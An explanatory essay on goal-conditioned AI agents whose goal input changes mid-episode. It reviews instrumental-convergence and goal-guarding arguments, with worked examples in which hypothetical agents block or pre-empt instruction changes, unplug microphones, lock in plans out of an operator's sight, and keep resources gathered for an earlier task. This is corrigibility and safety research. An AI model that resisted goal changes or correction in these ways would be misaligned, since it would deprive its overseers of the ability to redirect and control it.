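# Changing an AI agent's goal mid-episode: resistance, anticipation and the resources left behind

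## Goal inputs, episodes and the two questions

A goal-conditioned agent is an AI system that receives its goal as an input, alongside its observations of the world. Examples include a robot arm that acts on typed instructions and a language model that works through a job described in its system prompt (the text an operator places before the conversation). Because the goal is an input, one trained system can do many jobs, and an operator can switch it from one job to another without retraining it, even while it is acting. The agent may resist the change, and it may still hold resources it gathered for the old job.

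### Policies, rewards and episodes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each time step. The agent's *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes each action a when the world is in state s. An *episode* is one complete run, from a starting state to a final step. After the final step, the world returns to a starting state and a new episode begins. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples of episodes.

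The *value function* V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. Distant rewards usually count for less, since each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and a robot is three steps away from a single reward of 1 for picking up an apple, its present state has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an additional input. The value function needs g too, because a state's value depends on the goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a single learned function V(s, g) that generalises over goals as well as states. If a banana lies ten steps from the robot's hand, the same state that was worth 0.73 under the apple goal is worth about 0.35 under the banana goal.

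*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a goal as a yes-or-no test on states and gives the agent a reward of −1 at every step where the test fails. In its simulated pushing task, the agent passes the test when a box is within a small distance of a target position. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) builds goals from simple relations in a 3D game world, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step in which its goal holds. In both papers, choosing a goal g means choosing a reward function R_g.

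The training program repeatedly draws a goal and a starting state, runs the policy with that goal in its input, gives the reward R_g, and adjusts the policy towards actions that received more reward. In both of these projects the goal stays the same for the whole episode. Robots that learn by copying human demonstrations, without any reward, also lack experience of goals that change mid-episode. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, point out that policies which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements are generally built on the assumption that each episode has one instruction.

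Hindsight replay, the technique that gave Andrychowicz and colleagues their title, changes the goal only after an episode has ended. If the arm missed its target, the program relabels the record with a goal that the arm did reach, so that the policy can learn from the failure how to reach that other goal. Every relabelled step has the same substitute goal before and after the action, so a policy can train on any number of relabelled goals without meeting a step at which the goal changes.

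### What a goal switch changes

A *goal switch* is a change of the goal input during an episode, while the state of the world carries over. In *DeRail* (2026), a paper on robot policies, a source instruction holds from step 0 until a target instruction replaces it at step t_s. The episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the target task from wherever it is at that point. The switch changes the policy's input from (s, g₁) to (s, g₂) and leaves the state s the same, whereas a new episode would reset it.

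That state s contains the results of everything the agent has done for g₁ so far, including the arm hanging over the apple, the cupboard it opened, and any money it spent or files it downloaded. The environment still responds to actions as it did before, because the goal affects only what the agent does. Andrychowicz and colleagues rely on this when they relabel old episodes.

Memory usually carries over as well. Stooke and colleagues changed the goal after the first third of a lengthened episode, and in comparison runs they also reset the agent's internal state at that moment. The two sets of scores were almost equal, so in that case the old memory did no harm. Pending actions can also carry over, because many robot policies produce a short run of actions at a time. In the *DeRail* experiments, the researchers discarded the unexecuted actions and cleared the cached context at the switch,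 so any remaining influence of the old task must have come from the policy and the scene in front of it.

Sutton and Barto require that a goal lie outside the agent's direct control. Whether a goal input meets this condition depends on how the system is engineered, and some systems fail to meet it. For example, a kitchen robot that receives new instructions through a microphone on the counter can unplug the microphone if its arm can reach it.

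A decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing its settings can change which outcome it brings about. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can either run into a ghost and die or escape and reach a cherry or an apple. A program that picks whichever outcome has the most points is retargetable from death to fruit, because if death has the most points, swapping its points with the cherry's makes the program go for the cherry. A program that runs into the ghost whatever the points are is not retargetable in this way.

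Turner and Tadepalli, who later connect retargetability with power-seeking, apply the term to the procedure that trains a policy. A policy trained by a retargetable procedure may not be retargetable itself, though the two properties are easy to confuse. For example, a procedure can produce an apple-fetching robot from apple data and a banana-fetching robot from banana data, even if the finished robot ignores a new instruction halfway through a reach.

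### Why an agent might protect its goal

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008, had written of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources, if it could do so without giving anything up, to keep checking that it had really made 32. He also notes that gathering more may not be worthwhile where resources are hard to get or rivals already hold them.

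*Goal-content integrity* is the intermediate aim most directly relevant to goal switches. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason now to prevent anyone from altering them. This doesn't apply to subgoals, which any competent agent revises all the time. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a book-loving agent that picks up the goal of burning books from a malicious arsonist and then works against everything it used to want. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, such as an agent rewriting its goals to make a commitment that others can trust, or dropping part of a goal that takes too many resources to store. The argument may not apply to an agent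 whose goal is merely an input, because such an agent may have no lasting goal to protect.

### The apple and the banana

Li and colleagues mention the everyday case of a user who asks a robot for the apple and a moment later wants the banana. The arm might be halfway to the apple when the instruction changes.

If the arm turns and fetches the banana, that is *compliance*, even if it doesn't turn instantly. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), for example, a robot briefly kept moving towards its old target after each switch, then redirected and grasped the new one.

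*Inertia* is when the arm still delivers the apple, or stalls, because the policy no longer responds to its goal input. It involves no incentive to resist the change. Li and colleagues told a robot that was putting alphabet soup in a basket to fetch the salad dressing instead. When they changed the instruction at control step 8, the robot followed the new one in 7 of 10 trials. When they changed it at step 16, the robot followed it in one trial and still put the soup in the basket in seven. Inertia can explain these failures without assuming that the robot had an incentive to keep its original goal.

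*Resistance* means spending effort to prevent, delay or refuse the switch. The arm might unplug the microphone to keep the apple as its goal, even though this doesn't bring the apple any closer. A language-model agent might decline the new instruction in words, or edit the file it reads its instructions from.

*Anticipation* is when the agent acts differently before a switch because one may happen. This can be harmless or even useful. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025), in *A tale of two goals*, gave agents the next goal along with the current one and rewarded them for reaching each. Such agents have a reason to reach the first goal in a position from which they can still reach the second, whereas an agent that receives only the current goal can end up unable to reach the next one. An arm that anticipates a change of mind might take a path between the two fruits, or it might rush to grab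 the apple before the user can speak again. Anticipation can also be a form of resistance, as when the arm unplugs the microphone in advance.

Bringing the banana suggests that the robot followed the instruction, but perhaps it would have gone for the banana anyway. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) makes the general point that success doesn't prove a robot is following instructions when the scene and the instruction suggest the same behaviour. Its test keeps the scene fixed and changes only the instruction, from the start of the episode. In physical trials with the changed instruction, two robot policies still picked up the original target 74.2% and 90.8% of the time, and the newly named object only 5.8% and 3.3% of the time.

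If the robot brings the apple anyway, it may be inert or it may be resisting. Changing the instruction won't distinguish the two, because a robot that refuses an instruction and one whose policy does not register it can move in exactly the same way. A better test gives the robot a way to interfere with the switch, such as a button on the table that blocks new instructions and takes a few seconds to press. An inert robot has no reason to press the button, though it may bump it by accident. A resisting robot that has learned what the button does will take the time to press it, and should stop once it learns that someone has cut the button's wire.

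A test for anticipation compares how two agents move in the same scene before any new instruction arrives. One has learned to expect changes, and the other has learned that the first instruction always stands. If they move differently, that is evidence of anticipation, whichever fruit each one fetches.

The remedy depends on which of these is happening. An inert policy probably needs training data in which the right action changes when the instruction does. Resistance, where it exists, comes from an incentive, so more examples of switching may not help much if the agent still does better by avoiding the switch.

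### Two separate questions

The first question is whether a goal-conditioned agent learns to follow, ignore, anticipate or resist a goal switch, and how much that depends on whether its goal changed within episodes during training. The second is whether the resources it gathered under the first goal remain usable, and dangerous, under the next.

Answering the first question does not settle the second. An agent that accepts every new goal is under control, but the resources it holds may not be. Suppose a company tells an agent to find it the cheapest freight contracts. Over a week the agent collects passwords to suppliers' systems, a line of credit and a dozen rented servers. The operator then tells it to write a market report, and it complies at once. The agent still has the passwords, credit and servers, because they are part of the state s, which switching the goal does not change.

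Some of what the agent holds will be of little use for the report, but Bostrom expects resources like money and computing power to serve almost any goal. Researchers have since made this idea precise by averaging a state's value over many goals. So the agent starts its report with far more power than anyone would have given it just to write one. If the next instruction comes from a careless user, or from a thief who has taken over the operator's account, better compliance makes the leftover resources more dangerous, because an agent that complies with every switch lets that person use all of them.

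Taking the resources away does not settle the first question either, since a robot with an empty gripper can still ignore the word "banana". But the two problems overlap in one way, because an agent with an incentive to resist can use the resources it has gathered to do so. A copy of the freight agent that keeps looking for contracts on a rented server would be much harder to redirect than a robot arm above a fruit bowl.

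## Does the argument for goal protection apply to a goal supplied as input?

The argument for goal-content integrity concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. A robot arm that receives the instruction "apple" may or may not have fetching apples as a final goal. If it does, it has a reason to stop the operator from changing the instruction. If it has a different final goal, or none, it may have no such reason.

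### The argument premise by premise

Bostrom states the argument in two sentences. Written out for an arm whose instruction is about to change from "apple" to "banana", it needs five premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends past the moment of the change. The arm's goal covers apples delivered later as well as now.
2. After the change, the agent will act on the new goal.
3. Acting on the new goal will achieve less of the old one. An arm that is fetching bananas delivers no apples.
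4. The agent judges its present options, including whether to allow the change, by the goal it has now.
5. It can prevent or delay the change at a cost smaller than the loss.

If all five hold, the arm has good reason to prevent the change.

The goal doesn't have to extend far into the future for the argument to apply. An agent that plans only two steps ahead loses something if the change spoils its second step. The agent doesn't have to care about its own survival either. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops if the others have the same goal.

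The premise that an agent will achieve less of its old goal if the goal changes has exceptions. Suppose a paperclip-making agent has a rule against killing people, and loses the rule at a time when killing wouldn't help it make paperclips. It goes on acting as it did before, so it achieves just as much of its old goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button changes its only goal to pushing the right one, and pushing the right button changes it back. The agent can't push the left button even once without changing its goal, so changing the goal is the best way to serve it. Bostrom adds that other people may have preferences about an agent's goals, which can give the agent a reason to change them.

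Bostrom moves from the claim that something would help with most goals to the claim that many agents will probably pursue it, which makes it easy to overlook the premise that pursuing it is worth the effort and risk. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, yet few try to become one, given the time it takes and the risk of failure. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If raising the probability of success is enough, then an arm that is already 99% certain to deliver its apple promotes its goal by pressing a blocking button that makes this 99.1%, even though pressing the button may not be worth the trouble.

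For a goal supplied as input, the most important premise is that the agent judges the future by its present goal. Omohundro bases this premise on utility functions, which assign a number to every possible outcome. A system that plays both chess and checkers has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function lets it do so consistently. An agent whose utility function counts apples gives a low number to any future with few apples, even one in which someone has replaced that function. Omohundro therefore expects almost all such systems to protect their utility functions from modification.

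But an agent can plan well without caring about the future in this way. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a hedonist who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that this person could be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in the relevant sense. An arm could likewise care about apples only while the instruction is "apple". It might plan very well and still have no reason to keep the instruction from changing. So the premise doesn't follow from intelligence. It describes one kind of goal, which a given agent may not have.

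### What a goal-conditioned agent's goal might be

On one reading, the goal is whatever the input currently contains. An arm that receives "apple" then has a lasting goal of fetching apples, and it tries to maximise

Σₜ R_apple(sₜ),

the apple reward summed over all the remaining steps, even the steps after the instruction changes. A goal switch replaces this goal with another, so the argument for goal protection applies in full.

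On another reading, the agent has a standing rule, "score well on whatever the input says". It tries to maximise

Σₜ R_{gₜ}(sₜ),

where gₜ is the goal in the input at step t. The input is then an observation, like a traffic light, and a goal switch changes no final goal. The agent still has something to protect, since an engineer could retrain it to save electricity instead, and by Omohundro's argument it would have a reason to prevent that.

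The agent may also have no goal in this sense. Training may have given it only habits, such as reaching for red round things when the input contains "apple", and it may not plan for any outcome. Gallow asks why an intelligent system would need desires at all, given that so much existing technology works without them. Bostrom warns against projecting motives onto simple machines, as people do when they say a vending machine is taking a long time to "think" about their hot chocolate. The robot that kept putting soup in the basket after its instruction changed may have been acting from habit.

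These readings predict different behavior when the agent can interfere with its input. Suppose the arm has time for four deliveries, and the operator will change "apple" to "banana" after the first. A button on the table blocks new instructions. A dial changes the new instruction to "touch the table", which the arm could do ten times in the time left. Using either device takes as long as one delivery. The numbers below are the scores each agent expects by its own standard.

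| What the agent has learned | Does nothing | Presses the button | Turns the dial | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting goal of fetching apples | 1 | 3 | 0 | Presses the button |
| The standing rule | 4 | 3 | 10 | Turns the dial |
| The standing rule, with bananas so far away that it could deliver only one | 2 | 3 | 10 | Turns the dial, or presses the button if there is no dial |
| Habits only | – | – | – | Ignores both, unless training rewarded similar movements |

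The arm with a lasting apple goal gains nothing from an easy new goal such as touching the table, because that delivers no apples. It would make the effort to block "banana" however close the bananas were. The arm with the standing rule blocks "banana" only when bananas are hard to fetch. So a researcher who sees an arm press the button can learn more by moving the bananas closer. If the arm stops pressing, it was probably avoiding a difficult task rather than protecting a lasting apple goal.

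An arm that acts from habit might also press the button if pressing similar buttons earned it reward during training. A better test of whether the arm plans to keep its goal would use a new kind of blocking device that the arm understands but hasn't used.

The standing rule can also refer either to the text in the input or to what the operator is asking for. If it refers to the operator's request, turning the dial doesn't help the agent, because the operator still wants a banana. The agent then has a reason to keep the input accurate, much as Omohundro expects agents to protect the systems that measure their utility from corruption. If the rule refers only to the text, the agent has no reason to regard turning the dial as corruption, because "touch the table" counts as much as any other instruction.

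If the goal stays the same throughout every training episode, gₜ always equals the first goal and the two sums above are identical. An agent with a lasting apple goal then gets the same reward as one with the standing rule, so training can't favour either. If goals change within episodes, the result depends on how the training program scores the steps after the change.

### The timing problem

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to protect even a final goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) starts from instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. The paper calls this means-rationality and distinguishes it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom want their conclusion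 to hold for almost any final goal, so they can appeal only to means-rationality.

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose the goal by the second morning unless she presses a "goal-preserve" button before then. She paints all through the first day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer has the goal, and she stops painting. According to Southan and colleagues, Marian has at no point failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time. They call this the timing problem. They claim that giving up a goal isn't irrational, though they don't deny that keeping it usually makes it easier to achieve.

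The obvious reply, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows it won't be unless she presses. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later, as Marian would if she threw away her paint. But they make an exception for giving up the goal itself, because a person who abandons a goal can fail to achieve it only afterwards, when it is no longer their goal.

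In an online discussion of the paper, critics answered that this is the wrong test. They argued that a person is instrumentally irrational if they have a goal and don't take the necessary means to it, which is true of Marian on the first day. Failing to achieve the goal isn't enough, since a rational person can fail through bad luck. The critics seem right about any agent that ranks its options by how well they serve its present goal. For such an agent, losing the goal and losing the paint are both bad because they leave the wall half painted.

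Part of the disagreement is about what rationality requires. On a narrow-scope view, a person who has an end must take the means to it. On a wide-scope view, the person must only avoid having the end while not taking the means, and can do so by dropping the end. The wide-scope view makes abandoning a goal seem less irrational, but it doesn't quite excuse Marian, who on the first day still has the end and is already declining the means.

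Another part of the disagreement is about what a goal is. One critic argued that if someone doesn't mind whether a report gets finished, finishing it isn't that person's goal. The paper defines a goal more broadly, as an end that an agent intends to bring about, because a superintelligence may not care about its goals the way humans do. In the same discussion, Southan imagined an altruist, an egoist and an AI whose final goal is to destroy buildings. Southan would want an explanation of why even the altruist and the egoist should protect their goals, and doubted that any explanation would be convincing.

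Southan and colleagues also assume that if Marian is irrational, she must be irrational at some moment. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's opposing view that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a would-be novelist might have a good reason to do something else each day and never write the novel. If Tenenbaum is right, checking Marian's two days one moment at a time could miss what is wrong with them. It would still be hard to say what is wrong, because unlike the novelist, she no longer has the goal at the end.

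An engineer doesn't need to settle much of this to predict what the arm will do. If training has produced an agent that picks whichever action leads to the most apples, it will press the blocking button, even if letting the goal go would have been equally rational. If the agent is instead indifferent to what happens after a switch, it won't press the button, even if Marian's critics are right about her. Southan accepts that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality, but objects that an argument from those reasons needs more assumptions, and covers fewer kinds of agent, than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted. These limits matter less for goal-conditioned agents, because their designers can study the training that shaped them and don't need an argument that covers every possible mind.

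### Do most goals favour their own preservation?

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has desires and that they could be anything, then asks what it would probably do if its desires were drawn at random. In the model, each complete way the world could turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. These numbers are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount.

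Under this model, an agent facing a single choice between two acts is equally likely to favour either, because its desires are random. Goal preservation is different because a change of desires affects later choices. In Gallow's example, the agent can keep its desires and then choose between outcomes a and b, or it can take on new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares only about which outcome it gets, there is a 50% chance that it prefers b and so wants to keep its desires. Otherwise it prefers a and is indifferent to the change, because it will get a either way.

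The bias remains if the agent may also care about the change itself. The agent then compares the value of changing its desires and getting outcome a with the value of the better of two alternatives, keeping its desires and getting a or keeping them and getting outcome b. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If all three values come from the same distribution, the probability is two-thirds, because each is equally likely to be the largest and two of them involve keeping the desires. With nine outcomes instead of two, the same reasoning gives nine-tenths.

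So the bias comes from the options the change would close off. Gallow finds a similar bias in a game where the agent is offered a different prize each day and can take it or wait. An agent with random desires will probably wait on the first day, because it compares one prize with the best of all the later ones.

Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Gallow's result is weaker than Bostrom's claim. Gallow finds only a bias against having one's desires changed, meaning that the agent is more likely to avoid such a change than it would be if it picked among its options at random. This is different from a bias towards retaining desires, because an agent that dies avoids having its desires changed but doesn't retain them. Similarly, an arm that switches itself off just before "banana" arrives avoids a change of goal but doesn't deliver any more apples.

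The model also can't be used to predict how much the agent would give up to protect its goal. If the agent's desires are random, it might happen to like or dislike the seconds spent pressing a button, just as it might any other feature of the world. To predict whether the arm will give up one delivery to save three, we need to know that it values apples and how much it values them.

A larger problem with applying the result to goal-conditioned agents is that their desires aren't drawn at random. Gallow says that training an agent for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task, but puts this concern aside. For an arm with a lasting apple goal, the table gives a more definite answer than the random model could. For an arm with the standing rule, a change of instruction isn't a change of desires, so Gallow's result doesn't directly apply, though it might apply to an attempt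 to retrain the arm with a different rule.

Gallow also considers agents that can bind themselves to a plan, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The premise that the agent will act on the new goal after the change need not hold for such agents. Before "banana" arrives, an arm with a lasting apple goal could load the movements for three more apples into a motor controller that ignores new instructions. It would then not need to protect its goal input. An operator who watched only the blocking button would miss this, although the result is the same as if the arm had pressed it.

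### When the goal comes from training

The arguments so far take the agent's goal as given. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks what would have to be true for an AI system to protect a goal it acquired in training while that training is still going on. Such a system would be protecting its goal from further training, which adjusts the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds to every input. A goal switch changes one input and leaves those numbers alone. An arm with the standing rule could therefore welcome every goal switch and still have a reason to prevent training from altering the rule.

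Carlsmith examines what he calls the classic goal-guarding story, in which a model has a goal that extends beyond the current training episode. The model works out that training will change this goal if it performs badly, so it performs well and pursues its own goal later. The story holds only if the model benefits from having agents with its goal around in the future, which Carlsmith finds plausible. Good performance must also protect the goal, and the power that agents with that goal eventually gain must be worth the wait.

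The second of these requirements is doubtful. In its extreme form, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, a model's goals stop changing once it deliberately aims for reward. On this hypothesis, no other goal would get more reward, so training can improve only the model's skills. Carlsmith compares this to an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. The altruist works hard at stacking so that the machine won't alter anything else. But after a million years the altruist may well have come to love bricks, because the habits and tastes that make someone good at stacking aren't fully separate from that person's values.

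A goal-conditioned policy takes its goal as a separate input, but some of what it has learned to aim for may be stored elsewhere. After months of fetching apples, an arm could still tend to reach for apples when the input is "banana". Such a tendency lies somewhere between a habit and a lasting goal, and the three readings are probably too simple for many trained agents.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out a further problem. If a model performs well in training so that it can later make paperclips, it would have performed just as well for the sake of staples. Training therefore puts no pressure on the model to keep paperclips as its goal, and the goal might drift. A model that expected to end up wanting staples would gain little from protecting its place in the future, and Carlsmith guesses that it wouldn't try to. Smaller changes might not matter as much. A paperclip maximiser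 might still be glad to give power to a successor that wants only blue paperclips, even though the successor would spend some of the resources on paint.

Resisting a goal switch requires much less than the goal-guarding story does. The arm's apple goal has to last only until the end of the afternoon, and the arm doesn't need to know how training works. It also doesn't need to trust that good behaviour will preserve its goal, because the button blocks the new instruction directly. Evidence against the goal-guarding story is therefore not strong evidence that an agent would let an operator change its instruction mid-episode.

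Carlsmith gives one reason to expect agents to tolerate goal changes. If an agent's goals change routinely and it spends much of its time trying to prevent this, it will achieve little and earn less reward. Carlsmith finds it fairly plausible that training would make agents tolerate some changes to goals they pursue within an episode, but is less sure about goals that extend beyond the episode, since training never directly rewards the agent for achieving those. The same reasoning suggests that an arm that experiences many goal switches in training will learn to tolerate them, unless blocking them earns more reward.

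## How the scoring of an episode decides whether resisting a change pays

Suppose the arm delivers one apple, its instruction changes to "banana", and it then delivers three bananas. Its score for the episode is 1 if only the first instruction counts, 3 if only the last one counts, and 4 if each delivery is scored against the instruction in force when it was made. Whoever writes the training program chooses the rule. An agent that has learned to maximise its score may accept a goal switch under one rule but gain by blocking it under another.

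### Four ways to score an episode

As before, gₜ is the goal in the input at step t, and R_g is the reward function for goal g. The episode has T steps. A plan's value is its average score, written E[…], over all the ways the goal might change.

Under *initial-goal scoring*, the first goal counts for the whole episode, so the value of a plan is

E[ Σₜ R_{g₁}(sₜ) ].

Under *current-goal scoring*, each step counts towards the goal in the input at that step:

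E[ Σₜ R_{gₜ}(sₜ) ].

Under *final-goal scoring*, the last goal counts for the whole episode, including the steps the agent took before it had heard of that goal:

E[ Σₜ R_{g_T}(sₜ) ].

The program can also score a plan *as if no switch would come*. At step k, the value of the plan is then

E[ Σ_{t≥k} R_{gₖ}(s̃ₜ) ],

where s̃ₜ is the state the plan would lead to if the goal stayed at gₖ until the end. If the goal changes anyway, the same calculation starts again with the new goal. The program can't always get this number by adding up the rewards in a finished episode, because the imagined future may not have happened. It has to estimate it.

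An agent in the arm with a lasting apple goal values its future by initial-goal scoring, while an agent in the arm with the standing rule uses current-goal scoring.

### Two machines and a way to block the switch

An agent has 12 steps to make parts. At the start, its goal is to make parts of type A. With probability 1/2, its input changes after step 6 to specify type B instead. The agent knows this in advance, and it always works on the type its input currently specifies. Under each goal, only parts of the type specified are worth anything.

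Working by hand, the agent makes one part per step, of either type. It has three ways to do better:

- It can build a specialised machine. This takes 2 steps, and the machine then makes 2 parts per step, but only of type A.
- It can build a general machine. This takes 3 steps, and the machine then makes 2 parts per step of either type.
- It can spend 2 steps blocking the input, so that the goal stays at A, and then build the specialised machine.

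If the switch comes when the agent has only the specialised machine, it goes back to working by hand. Building a general machine at that point would use up 3 of the 6 remaining steps and still give only 6 parts. The three plans therefore produce:

| Plan | If the goal stays at A | If the input would change to B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised machine | 20 A | 8 A, then 6 B |
| General machine | 18 A | 6 A, then 12 B |
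| Block, then specialised machine | 16 A | 16 A |

Under a given scoring rule, a plan's expected score is the average of its scores in the two outcomes. For the specialised machine, initial-goal scoring counts only A parts, which gives (20 + 8)/2 = 14. Current-goal scoring counts all the parts, which gives (20 + 14)/2 = 17. Final-goal scoring counts only the 6 B parts if the switch happens, which gives (20 + 6)/2 = 13.

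| Scoring rule | Specialised | General | Block | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-goal | 14 | 12 | 16 | Block |
| Current-goal | 17 | 18 | 16 | General machine |
| Final-goal | 13 | 15 | 16 | Block |
| As if no switch | 20 | 18 | 16 | Specialised machine |

The best plan differs between rows, although the world and the agent's abilities are the same, because the scoring changes whether blocking is better than simply building the specialised machine. Blocking takes 2 steps of machine work, which would have made 4 parts, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a switch times the score lost in a switch is more than 4. The probability is one half. Under initial-goal scoring the agent would lose 12 points (20 − 8) in a switch, an expected loss of 6, and under final-goal scoring it would lose 14, an expected loss of 7, so blocking is worthwhile in both cases. Under current-goal scoring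 it would lose only 6, because the B parts count too, and the expected loss of 3 is too small to justify blocking. When the agent scores its plans as if no switch would come, it expects to lose nothing, so it would not give up even one part to block the input.

An agent has less reason to resist when switches are rare. Under both initial-goal and final-goal scoring, blocking stops being the best plan once the probability of a switch falls below one in three. Under current-goal scoring, blocking is never the best plan, because the general machine scores 18 whether or not the goal changes.

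Under initial-goal scoring, blocking the switch helps only because the agent is assumed to obey its input. An agent that could keep making A parts after the switch would build the specialised machine, ignore the new instruction and score 20, which is more than it would score by blocking the switch.

Scoring an episode as if the goal will not switch removes the agent's reason to block a switch, but also its reason to prepare for one. The agent expects 20 from its specialised machine but gets 17 on average when scored by the goals actually in force, one less than the general machine would have earned. An operator who uses this rule accepts some waste in exchange for an agent with no incentive to influence whether the goal changes.

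### How current-goal scoring can reward interference

Blocking the change can still give the agent its highest score under current-goal scoring, even though work on the new goal counts in full. Suppose blocking takes 1 step instead of 2, and the general machine takes 4 steps instead of 3. The scores are then 17 for the specialised machine, 16 for the general machine and 18 for blocking.

The agent blocks the switch because the switch would leave it with a useless machine, and preparing for both goals is no longer worthwhile. Like the arm that blocked "banana" only when bananas were far away, it has no attachment to its present goal. Its earlier preparation has made one goal easier to score on than the other. How useful each machine would be after a switch therefore affects the agent's incentive to resist, as well as what the agent might do with the machine later.

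The same rule can also give an agent a reason to change its own goal, as the arm had when it could turn the dial. *Reward function learning the value function*, a blog post, describes a robot in a small grid with two pizzas in the north and a patch of mud in the south. Cooking both pizzas earns 1, washing the mud earns 0.5, and each turn subtracts 0.05 until the robot switches itself off. A square at the eastern end sets the robot's goal to cooking, and one at the western end sets it to washing. Until the robot visits one of them, each goal counts for half.

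Under current-goal scoring, one optimal plan is to go east and set the goal to cooking, cook the pizzas, go west and set the goal to washing, then wash the mud, which scores 1.05. The robot spends most of its time walking between the two squares so that each job counts in full when the robot does it. Under final-goal scoring, the robot cooks the pizzas first and then walks over to make cooking its goal, so that the goal fits the work it has already done. This plan scores 0.8.

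*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a formal test for this kind of incentive. The test caps the value the agent expects after a change of goal at the value it would expect if the goal stayed the same, then checks whether the best action is still the same. If the cap changes the best action, the agent had something to gain from changing its goal.

### Agents that foresee their own change of goal

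An agent's behaviour depends on both the scoring rule, which determines what counts towards its score, and its predictions about its own later actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates these two factors for an agent that can affect its own reward function, the program that turns states of the world into rewards.

The main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for each rock and each diamond. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares let the agent flip the numbers itself.

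A standard reinforcement learning agent uses current-goal scoring, adding up whatever rewards it will receive, so it does best to set both numbers to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues consider agents that judge the whole future by the reward function (RF) they have when planning, which they call "current-RF optimization". Despite the name, this amounts to initial-goal scoring for an agent planning at the first step.

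Such an agent can still make either of two predictions about itself. One is that it will act on its new reward function after the change. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that predicts this "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency, meaning that the agent's preferred plan changes over time. In the grid, this agent walks around the user, leaves the two numbers alone and gathers rocks. It is the agent in the initial-goal row of the table, and it blocks the switch because it predicts that it would otherwise act on the new reward function.

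The other agent, called "TI-ignoring", plans as if all its later actions will serve its present reward function, so it has no reason to avoid the user or flip the numbers. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds. This agent corresponds to the row for scoring as if no switch would come. The correction depends on the layout, because the user stands next to the agent's starting square and an agent indifferent to correction has no reason to make a detour to get it.

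Everitt and colleagues derive these results for optimal agents from diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it counts. In the diagram for the TI-ignoring agent, no path leads from the next reward function to any reward it counts, so the agent has no incentive to influence that function. Even when such a path exists, an agent may have no incentive.

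The proof that a TI-considering agent wants only to preserve its reward function needs three assumptions:

1. The reward function is *private*, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
2. It is *uninformative*, so it tells the agent nothing about how the world works.
3. It is *state-based*, so rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in place later.

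The TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function as long as that function is private and rewards are state-based. Everitt and colleagues point out that if other parties can see the reward function, the agent may want to change it to show that it is willing to cooperate.

These assumptions are hard to meet for an agent that takes instructions in words. If a supplier can read the freight agent's instructions, those instructions affect how the supplier bargains, so they aren't private. The arm can infer from the word "banana" that there is probably a banana within reach, so that instruction is informative. An agent might seek or avoid a new instruction for reasons like these even if it doesn't care about its present goal.

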